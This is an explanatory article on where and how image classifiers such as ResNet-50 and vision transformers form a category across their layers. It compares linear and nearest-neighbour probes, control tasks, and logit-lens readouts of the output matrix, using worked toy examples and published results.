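# How image classifiers form a category for an image, layer by layer

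## What does it mean for a category to form inside an image classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. It receives the photograph as a grid of colour values and produces a score for each label. It has anywhere from a handful of layers to a few hundred, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the numbers it receives. The colour of a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a Siberian husky, while the final scores are usually enough, so the category forms somewhere in between. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to find out where it forms and what it is made from, and their answers differ partly because they have used the same words for different measurements.

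### One photograph, two networks

A photograph of a husky cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network passes small arrays of weights, called filters, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. The sum is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design of ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each seven pixels square. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages. From stage to stage, the grid shrinks (56 positions on a side, then 28, 14 and 7) while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages each channel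 over the 49 remaining positions, which leaves a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

What made this design new was the way each block hands on its result. A block computes some function F of its input h and then adds the input back:

h_new = h + F(h)

The block thus adds a change to a running vector instead of replacing it. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) unrolls the formula to show that the state at a deep layer equals the state at any earlier layer plus the outputs of all the blocks between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector of a transformer the residual stream, a term now used for both kinds of network. For the original ResNet, the sum is only approximate because the network sets negative values to zero after each addition and transforms the whole stream wherever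 a new stage changes its width.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting the husky photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned projection turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the ViT-Base model, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. In front of them, the network puts one extra vector called the class token, which is the same for every photograph.

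All 197 vectors then pass through twelve blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream of every token. In the attention layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, including itself. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. The class token starts out identical for a husky and a teapot, so anything specific to the husky must reach it through attention. After the last block, the network normalises the class token and computes the label from it, and most classifiers discard the 196 image tokens. Some vision transformers average the image tokens instead and don't need a class token. The standard classifier for DINOv2, a model that learned its features without labels, combines the class token with such an average.

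### From the last vector to a label

Both networks finish with the same operation. Call the final vector x: the averaged vector in ResNet-50, the normalised class token in ViT-Base. The network multiplies it by an output matrix E:

logits = E·x

E has one row, called the class vector, for each class. With a thousand classes, E is 1,000 by 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 1,000 by 768 in ViT-Base. (Most implementations also add a constant to each class's score, which the formula leaves out.) The product of the husky row with x is a single number, the husky logit. It equals the length of the row times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so if the rows have equal length, the highest logit goes to the class whose row is closest in direction to x. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) treats the class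 vector as the network's prototype of the class. The notation above comes from that paper; Dosovitskiy and colleagues use E for the projection that turns patches into tokens.

The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives a thousand probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the husky logit is 2 higher than the malamute logit, the network gives husky e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of malamute, whatever the other 998 logits are.

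In ViT-Base, every token has 768 numbers after every block, so anyone can multiply E by a state from the middle of the network to get logits. In ResNet-50, only the last stage has 2,048 channels, so E does not fit the output of earlier stages.

### ImageNet-1k and its tree of labels

The thousand classes come from ImageNet-1k, the dataset used in most experiments on this question. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe its 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs, each with exactly one label. They checked by hand whether the labelled object was present in 1,500 test images, and found five wrong labels. A photograph of a husky with a tennis ball would pass this check if it were labelled as a husky, even though the label omits the ball.

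The labels are nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. When ImageNet first appeared, Deng (2009) gave this branch as an example: mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, working dog, husky. The thousand classes are all at the ends of such branches, so "dog" is not a class, although 120 breeds of dog are. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) count 860 broader categories above the classes. Two of the broadest, artifacts and animals, together cover 95% of the images.

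Adding broad labels takes little extra work with this arrangement, because a researcher can look up a class's ancestors and attach them to all its images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does this with 55 broad concepts such as plant, tool and vehicle. One photograph can then be labeled as a husky, a dog and an animal, which lets researchers investigate which of the three a given layer distinguishes.

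The network normally learns only from the narrow label, such as "husky". *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) notes that none of the classifiers it examines used the class hierarchy in training. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so for a husky the loss is the same whether the remaining probability went to malamute or to teapot. If a middle layer still groups the dogs together, it does so without being explicitly trained to.

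In the best-known account of how an image classifier gets from pixels to a label, its layers detect edges, then parts, then objects. This account owes much to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which projected the activations of an eight-layer network back into pixels. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. Much later work in effect tests this account. But the account describes which patterns activate a channel, and a channel that responds to dog faces does not by itself determine whether the network will label a particular photograph a husky or a malamute.

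### Four claims about a layer

Suppose someone reports that the category "husky" has formed by block 8. At least four different claims could lie behind the sentence.

The weakest claim is that the class can be decoded from the activations at block 8. To test this, a researcher records those activations for many labelled images, trains a simple classifier (a probe) on them, and checks whether it correctly predicts the class of new images. The result is informative only if the researcher limits what the probe can compute, because the complete network already decodes the class from raw pixels. Even then, as Belinkov (2021) cautions in *Probing Classifiers*, it is not obvious what one can conclude from a good score.

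A second claim is that the state at block 8 points towards the network's own class vector. To test this, the researcher applies the final normalisation and E to the block-8 state, without training anything, and checks whether husky gets the highest logit. This test is stricter than decoding because it fixes in advance the direction in which the class must appear. A good layer might still fail it, because training fits E to the final vector, and the blocks between 8 and 12 can rotate, flip or recombine what they receive. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, argues that the output is a simple function of the last layer only, so the additive form of the stream does not guarantee that E is meaningful at earlier layers.

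Or the report may mean that images of the class cluster at block 8, with husky images closer to each other than to any other images. This claim is only about distances between activations and involves neither a trained probe nor the output matrix.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that the output would change if someone altered that information at block 8 and let the remaining blocks run. Only an intervention of this kind can establish use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also distinguishes information, meaning activity that correlates with something in the world, from use, meaning activity that has a role further downstream. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) separates "what information is present" in a vision transformer from what the network does with it.

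Even in a layer with only two numbers, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the first number is the picture's brightness and the second is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Brightness goes up in steps of 10 from one picture to the next, and dogs alternate with cats. A probe that checks the sign of the second number classifies every picture correctly. Yet each dog's nearest neighbour is a cat, about 10.2 away, while the nearest dog is 20 away. Now suppose a later layer flips the sign of the second number, and the class vectors match the flipped version. The network uses the second number to classify every picture correctly, but applying the output matrix to the earlier layer gives the wrong animal every time. In that earlier layer, the class can be decoded and the network uses it, but the images do not cluster by class and their states point away from the right class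 vector.

Conversely, information can be decodable but unused, as in the last block of an ordinary vision transformer. This block outputs a class token and 196 image tokens, but the network computes its label from the class token alone. Suppose a probe, given only the token that covers the husky's muzzle, identifies the breed correctly nine times in ten. No later step takes that token as input, so replacing it with zeros, or with a token from a photograph of a teapot, would leave all thousand logits unchanged. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) observe in *The Explainability Illusion* that training does not act on these final tokens either, because the loss does not depend on them. The image tokens that enter the last block can still matter a great deal, since the class token draws on them there for the final time.

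In the middle of a network, it is harder to tell from the wiring whether a category has formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that later layers may never use what the probe decodes. For example, a probe for huskies may detect snow, which often appears with them, and the later layers may or may not rely on snow too. A state can also influence the output through a signal that a simple probe recovers poorly, so weak decoding does not prove that the state is irrelevant.

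### One image's path and the average over many

Doimo and colleagues describe the successive activations of one image as a trajectory. For the husky, this is a list of vectors, one per layer. Some measurements need only that list and the network's weights. For instance, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the final classifier to the class token after each block and records where the correct class first scores highest. For this husky in this network, that might be block 9.

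Most published curves show an average over thousands of images at each layer, and the shape of that average need not resemble the path of any single image. If twelve photographs each switch from wrong to right in a single step, the first at block 1, the second at block 2, and so on, average accuracy rises in a straight line by one twelfth per block, even though none of the twelve changed gradually. Likewise, an accuracy of 70% at block 8 does not mean that each category is 70% formed.

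Clustering measures fall awkwardly between the two. To compute neighbourhood overlap with the class labels, Doimo and colleagues take an image, find its k nearest neighbours in a layer, and count what share of them belong to its class. Averaging these shares gives the figure for the layer:

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ (same-class neighbours of image i) / k

The share for the husky depends on which images its neighbours are drawn from, so it can change even when the husky's own activations stay the same. Doimo and colleagues drew the neighbours from 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and set k to 30. If the other classes were the 119 other dog breeds instead, many of the husky's nearest neighbours might be malamutes. With teapots and trucks as the other classes, a layer that did little more than tell fur from metal could give the husky a perfect score.

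Probes also depend on other images, though less strongly, because the images used to train a probe affect its result for any one image. When a researcher applies the network's own output matrix instead, other images affect the result only through the weights that training has already fixed.

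## What can a classifier trained on a middle layer show?

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. The probes were linear, meaning each class score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant.

### One probe for each layer

To probe ViT-Base after each of its twelve blocks, a researcher first freezes the network so that training the probes cannot alter its weights. The researcher then runs labelled photographs through it and saves the activations. Saving them is worth the disk space because probe training goes over the same photographs many times. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 photographs a second through ResNet-50, but could read the saved activations of 6,000 a second.

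Each block outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers, so the researcher has to decide what the probe receives. Laying all the vectors end to end (flattening them) gives 151,296 numbers. Averaging the image tokens gives 768, and so does taking the class token alone. Call the result h_k for block k. The probe for that block turns it into one probability per class:

p_k = softmax(W_k·h_k + b_k)

W_k holds a row of weights for each class, and b_k holds a constant for each class. Training adjusts both to minimise the average loss over N photographs:

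L_k = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_k(yᵢ)

Here p_k(yᵢ) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label of photograph i. The network's own training usually minimises the same loss, but for a linear probe the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then tests each probe on new photographs and plots accuracy against depth.

The same probes also show how the predictions for a single photograph change from layer to layer. The table shows how they might change for a photograph of a husky, using invented numbers and only three classes.

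| Block | Scores (husky, malamute, teapot) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.0 | 34%, 38%, 28% |
| 8 | 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 60%, 37%, 3% |
| 12 | 4.0, 1.0, −2.0 | 95%, 5%, 0.2% |

The top class is malamute after block 4 and husky after block 8. But each row comes from a different probe with its own weights, and the network never computes any of these probabilities. The rise from 34% to 60% could be partly due to the second probe fitting its layer better than the first.

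Most studies train the probe on the true labels, so it may correctly classify a photograph that the network gets wrong. The network's own predictions may be a better target for a researcher who wants to know how the network reached its answer. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, took this approach with object detectors, training a probe at each decoder layer to approximate the detector's raw output.

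### The first accuracy curves

Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50 at its input and after each of its 16 blocks. They averaged every channel over all positions before training the probes. On ImageNet validation photographs, the probes were right 1% of the time at the input, 6% after the first block, 24% after the seventh, 49% after the thirteenth and 69% after the last. Accuracy fell only once, by one percentage point, between the seventh and eighth blocks.

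Part of this curve comes from the averaging. At the input, it leaves just three numbers, the photograph's mean red, green and blue, so the 1% is a poor guide to what a linear classifier could do with all the pixels. Later blocks have more channels, so their probes receive more numbers. The largest single jump, ten points, comes between blocks 13 and 14, where the number of channels doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. But the number of channels can't explain the whole rise, because accuracy also climbs from 23% to 49% within the third stage, where the probes always receive 1,024 numbers.

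Some early layers of Inception v3, another convolutional network, have so many activations that a single probe would take up several gigabytes, so Alain and Bengio gave each of the 17 probes 1,000 activations chosen at random. Accuracy again rose smoothly with depth. The sampling treated the layers unequally, since 1,000 activations are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but about 0.2% of one with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that they had no simple fair solution.

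They also built a deliberately flawed network, with 128 layers for classifying handwritten digits and a connection that let the signal skip the first 64. The network trained successfully even though the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through its first half. Probes are probably best at showing whether layers are contributing, because it is hard to find another explanation when linear probes detect nothing in 64 consecutive layers.

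### Class tokens and averaged tokens

In a vision transformer, the shape of the curve depends on which tokens the probe reads. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of ViT-B/32. One computed its label from the class token, and the other had no class token and averaged the image tokens.

They trained their probes on only ten labelled photographs per ImageNet class. They used least-squares regression instead of the softmax loss, with a target of +1 for the correct class and −1 for every other class. Least-squares regression has an exact solution, so the probes needed no step-by-step training. Their outputs are scores rather than probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

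Raghu and colleagues trained probes on two models, one that classifies from the class token and one that classifies from the average of the tokens. The two accuracy curves were very similar when each probe used the same input as its model's own classifier, but they differed when the inputs were switched. In the class-token model, a probe on the averaged tokens was about as accurate as one on the class token until the last several layers, where it levelled off. In the averaging model, a probe on the first token alone, which starts as the top-left patch of the photograph, did very poorly in early layers but almost matched a probe on the average by the end.

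When a separate probe was trained on each token, single image tokens did well in the higher layers of the averaging model, and in the highest layer one token did about as well as all of them pooled. ResNet-50, which also averages over positions, behaved similarly. In the class-token model, single image tokens did poorly even near the output.

Two networks can classify equally well and still store the class in different places. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two designs work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. A researcher who probed only the averaged tokens of the class-token model might conclude that its last few blocks add nothing, when the improvement is in the class token.

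Probe accuracy also depends on the training data. Raghu and colleagues probed versions of the larger models ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet alone and versions trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Even in the middle layers, probes were about 30 percentage points more accurate on the JFT-300M models than on the ImageNet models. A statement like "the class becomes decodable at half depth" therefore describes one trained network and can't safely be extended to others with the same architecture.

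### Ninety thousand probes

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of measurements in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 image models, ranging from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, using 18 classification datasets. In each block they probed eight places, including the attention output, the inside of the feed-forward layer, and the residual stream as it leaves the block. They averaged the image tokens and left out the class token.

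Researchers usually probe the residual stream after the last block. The table compares this with two alternatives for the 307-million-parameter model of each family, with results averaged over the 18 datasets. The feed-forward column gives results for activations taken just after the non-linear function in the last block's feed-forward layer.

| Model family | Last residual stream | Last feed-forward activations | Best place in the network |
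|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained on labels) | 66.0% | +2.3 points | +4.4 points |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 78.0% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 (trained without labels) | 79.8% | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 (trained autoregressively) | 79.4% | +0.7 | +1.8 |

The last column is an upper bound, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place for each dataset by test accuracy. With eight places in every block to choose from, some of the gain must be luck. But the best places follow a pattern, with the feed-forward activations coming first in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the residual stream in 5.9%.

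Width alone can't explain how well a probe on the feed-forward activations does. In a standard vision transformer, the feed-forward layer expands each token to four times its width before shrinking it again, so a probe there has four times as many weights, which could give it an advantage. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, probed the expanded token just before and after the non-linear function. The width is the same at both points, but the results differed. For photographs with added speckle noise, the best probe reached 59.9% before the function and 63.4% after it. For clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, the order reversed, with 92.3% before and 85.3% after.

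The two studies also disagree on CIFAR-10. In the smaller study, which used an 86-million-parameter ViT and read the class token, probes on the feed-forward activations performed worst. In the larger study, which used a 307-million-parameter ViT and averaged the image tokens, probes on the last feed-forward activations scored 0.8 points higher than probes on the last residual stream. The choice of token may not be the only reason for the disagreement, since the models also differ in size.

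### What a rising curve leaves open

A rising curve shows that a weighted sum can pick out the class more easily at later layers. It doesn't show that the network is gathering more information about the class, because a layer computes its output from its input and so cannot contain information about the photograph that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside the raw contents of an image file, printed as digits and letters. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person decide whether to run.

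A model can also leave decodable information unused. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found apparent cases of this in models that take an image and a question and answer in words. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. In some cases, a linear probe could recover the property from the model's activations even though the model answered the question incorrectly.

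Matched images of this kind also solve part of the snow problem, because when two pictures differ only in the pedestrian, the probe can't succeed by recognising a background that usually appears with pedestrians. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator but much harder to make for a thousand ImageNet classes. They give better evidence that the pedestrian can be decoded from the layer, but showing that the network uses that information still takes an intervention.

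Probe accuracy may not keep rising with depth if the test photographs come from a different distribution than the training ones. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, probed frozen networks on datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the class. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is correlated with gender, so they scored each probe on the group it classified least accurately. Probes trained on the ordinary training portraits reached 56.0% on that group at the layer just before the output and 82.0% at the best earlier layer. They used some portraits from the shifted distribution to pick that earlier layer, but the gap is large. They suggest that the last layer has become too specialised to the training data.

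Odonnat and colleagues found something similar in a smaller study, where they probed a network on datasets it had not trained on. The last layers did worse the further the new images were from the training data. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset, the last layers were best again. The steadily rising curve thus seems to depend on testing a network on the task and the kind of images it learned from.

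### Random labels, untrained networks and smaller probes

A probe with enough weights can learn a task even when the layer does little to help. Flattening the output of ResNet-50's first stage gives 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816 numbers per photograph. A linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any labelling of 800,000 photographs perfectly, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training photographs is then no evidence about the layer, and even its accuracy on new photographs reflects both the layer and the probe.

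Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's share. They worked with ELMo, a language network, and with probes that predicted whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random type, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

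selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second one's high control score suggests it could have memorised most of its answers.

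Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe to memorise. A difference in probe accuracy between any two layers may therefore come from how easy they are to memorise from.

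They then tried to limit what the probes could learn. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped in this task, as did a well-chosen penalty on large weights. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help.

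Building a control task for photographs is less straightforward. The same word appears in both training and test sentences, but every test photograph is new, so if each photograph had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on the test set. One alternative would be to assign each dog breed at random to group A or group B and test the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. But a probe might then do well because the layer represents the breeds clearly, and the resulting low selectivity would reflect a strength of the layer.

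Language researchers have raised a similar objection to the original version. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too different from the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label.

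*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to subtracting accuracies. It scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline and treats low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe relied on.

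For image classifiers, an untrained network is a more natural baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random. The error rate fell from 8% at the start of the network to 2% further in, mostly at the first step that sets negative values to zero. Guessing among ten digits would give an error rate of 90%. If they had probed only the trained network, a layer's 98% accuracy would have looked like a result of training.

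The obvious comparison is therefore between the same layer before and after training, with the same pooling and kind of probe. This removes much of the advantage a layer gets from its width or from the architecture. The probe can still affect the result, because a flexible probe might make better use of trained activations than random ones. Digits are much easier to classify than ImageNet images, so the 2% should not be taken as typical of untrained networks.

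### Straight boundaries and near neighbours

Another way to limit what a probe learns is to give it no weights. A nearest-neighbour probe stores the activations of the training photographs, finds the K stored activations closest to those of a new photograph, and predicts the most common label among them. The share of neighbours with a given label can serve as the probability of that label. The share with the correct label is the photograph's neighbourhood overlap.

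In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur used such probes with K = 30 on small convolutional and fully connected networks. In a test on CIFAR-10, K values of 3, 10 and 30 gave nearly the same accuracies. The researchers defined a photograph's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which every probe agreed with the network's final answer.

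The two kinds of probe make different assumptions about the shape of a class. The region that a linear probe assigns to a class is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The class can extend any distance in irrelevant directions, because the probe can give them no weight. Nearest-neighbour probes allow a class to have any shape, even several separate clumps, but they need photographs of the same class to be close together. Every direction counts towards the distance, which is why brightness hid the class in the earlier example of dogs and cats.

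Suppose a layer outputs a single number for each photograph, and that number is near 0 for kettles, near −5 for half the teapots and near +5 for the other half. A nearest-neighbour probe classifies every photograph correctly. A linear probe has only one boundary, so it misclassifies one of the clumps. With equal numbers of kettles and teapots, its accuracy is at most 75%.

Baldock and colleagues compared linear and nearest-neighbour probes on VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. A linear probe could already separate all the training photographs after the first convolution, so its training accuracy was useless for comparing layers. They also trained linear probes on a random half of the photographs and tested them on the other half. The nearest-neighbour probes were less accurate than the linear ones until the classes had fully clustered. In earlier layers, some weighted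 sum of the activations distinguishes the classes, but other differences between the photographs still strongly affect which ones are neighbours.

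## What does the network's own output layer read in earlier layers?

A probe learns weights of its own, so its accuracy reflects the probe as well as the layer. The output-layer readout avoids this by using the classifier that the network already has. A researcher takes the state x of one token after block b and multiplies it by the output matrix E, which gives a logit for every class:

logits after block b = E·x_b

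E is the same at every block, so if the husky logit rises between blocks 7 and 8, the state must have changed.

### From words to images

The idea comes from language models, where researchers call it the logit lens. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced it using GPT-2, which predicts the next fragment of a text. The largest GPT-2 has 48 blocks and represents each fragment as a vector of 1,600 numbers. After the last block, it multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each of 50,257 possible fragments. The post applied the same matrix after earlier blocks. The first few blocks often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improved. After "model with 175", for instance, an early guess was "million".

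The architecture doesn't guarantee this. The post points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the matrix would then give nonsense when applied to the middle layers. It suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each block adds to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

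GPT-2 predicts from the final vector at every position, so its training fits the output matrix to all of them, but a standard vision transformer multiplies only the final class token by E. Reading the class token in the middle of the network is therefore close to the original method, while reading an image token applies E to a kind of vector it never multiplies in normal use. Vilas and colleagues did both, and most of their findings concern the image tokens.

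### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a state has only two numbers and the class vectors, each of length 1, are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (−1, 0). After some block, the state is (0.5, 0.1). The dog logit is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the cat logit is 0.50, so cat leads narrowly.

The next block adds (0.2, 0.9), which makes the state (0.7, 1.0). Since multiplication by E is linear, multiplying the added vector alone by E shows what the block contributed to each class.

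| Class | Logit before | Added by the block | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Dog | 0.46 | +0.70 | 1.16 |
| Car | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

The block raised both logits, but it raised dog's more than cat's, so dog now leads. After the softmax, dog's probability rises from 41% to 56% and cat's falls from 43% to 35%. Because only the differences between logits matter, a block's contribution to one class means little without its contributions to the other classes.

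Dog was only 0.04 behind cat before this block ran, and earlier blocks had already contributed to dog's score. Someone who recorded only the top class would see a switch from cat to dog and might conclude that this block alone detected the dog.

### The final normalisation

The example leaves out a step. Before multiplying by E, a vision transformer normalises the final state. It subtracts the mean of the token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. A readout that follows the network's own procedure does the same to the earlier state:

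logits after block b = E·norm(x_b)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this formula sets everything the remaining blocks would add to zero, so it gives the output the network would produce if those blocks did nothing. The exact formula varies between studies. *interpreting GPT* normalised the states but left out the learned weights and constants, and Vilas and colleagues write the readout simply as E·x.

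Normalisation makes it harder to divide a logit among blocks. Suppose the toy network divides each state by its length before applying E. The block lengthens the state from 0.51 to 1.22, so the normalised cat logit falls from 0.98 to 0.57, even though the block adds 0.20 to the raw cat logit. The normalised dog logit rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. The contributions add up exactly only if the researcher uses the same divisor before and after the block.

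Dividing by a positive number cannot change which class scores highest, but the learned weights and constants can, so readouts with and without them may give different top classes for the same state.

### Following the class token

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the readout to the class token of ViT-L/16, a 24-block model, for 5,000 images. They recorded the block at which the class in each of the top five places stopped changing. The top class tended to settle first, then the second, and so on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* used the same kind of readout to follow blurred and noisy photographs through the layers.

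This order may mean that the network settles its top category before starting on the second. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose something like this. They trained a simple classifier to tell from ViT-L/16's state which rank the network was currently settling, and it was right 63.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.

However, they also found much the same order in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. This may be partly because the gaps in a long list of random scores are usually widest at the top, so small later changes are less likely to change the top score's rank than to swap the fourth and fifth. An orderly sequence of readouts is therefore weak evidence of an orderly procedure unless an untrained network lacks that sequence.

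### Image tokens in seven vision transformers

Vilas and colleagues tested the readout on ImageNet-S, a selection of ImageNet photographs that comes with outlines of the labelled objects. They took five random validation photographs from each class. Three of their seven models were standard vision transformers of different depths and patch sizes (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16). The others were

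- a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes
- MIIL, whose initial training used a version of the larger ImageNet-21k dataset with better labels
- Refinement, which has an extra module that aligns all tokens with the class vectors
- GAP, which averages the image tokens instead of using a class token.

To score a token, they sorted the classes by logit and looked up the position of the correct one. If k classes have higher logits than the correct class, and there are |C| classes in all, the token's class identifiability is

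r = 1 − k / |C|

The dog's score in the toy example rises from 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 to 1. With a thousand classes, a token that ranks husky fifth scores 0.996. Having so many classes makes average scores look better than they are, since a token can rank 50 wrong classes above the right one and still score 0.95. The identifiability rate is a stricter measure, the percentage of image tokens that score exactly 1.

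| Model | Image tokens in the last block that rank the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | not given | not given |

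A random ranking would put the correct class first for 0.1% of tokens when there are a thousand classes and 1% when there are a hundred. The CIFAR-100 model had the easier task, so its 90% does not show that it is the best of the seven models.

The rates for the three standard models are surprising, because no later step in those networks uses the image tokens that leave the last block. A likely reason is that every token passes through the same weights. If the last block's weights push the class token towards the husky vector, they may do the same to any image token in a similar state. The averaging model has the lowest rate, even though it is the only one of the seven whose label comes directly from the average of these tokens. Its label can be right even when many individual tokens are wrong, because only their average has to point the right way.

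The output layer assigned at least one image token to the correct class in more images than the models classified correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the image tokens keep some information about the correct class even when the model misclassifies the image. That seems right, since a model with random weights did significantly worse. But ViT-B/32 has 49 image tokens per photograph and ViT-B/16 has 196, which gives many chances for at least one to match, and nobody could pick out the correct token without already knowing the image's class.

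These results also seem to conflict with the poor scores that Raghu and colleagues got from single image tokens in a class-token ViT-B/32. They trained their probes on ten photographs per class, which may have been too few, or the difference may come from the model they used.

Average identifiability rose with depth over the whole network in all seven models, for both class tokens and image tokens. The image tokens varied more, so some may form the class earlier than others.

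### Cutting tokens off from one another

An image token in ViT-B/32 starts as a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. To test whether a token could come to represent the image's class on its own, Vilas and colleagues set the attention between different image tokens to zero. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance.

They then left those connections intact and removed the attention between the image tokens and the class token. The rate stayed the same, so the image tokens evidently don't depend on the class token to gather class information and send it back to them.

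The fall to 0.12% shows that this trained network needs its image tokens to exchange information, but not that a single patch contains too little to identify the class. Cutting every connection gives the later blocks inputs unlike those in training, which alone might make them fail. A network trained from the start without the connections might do better.

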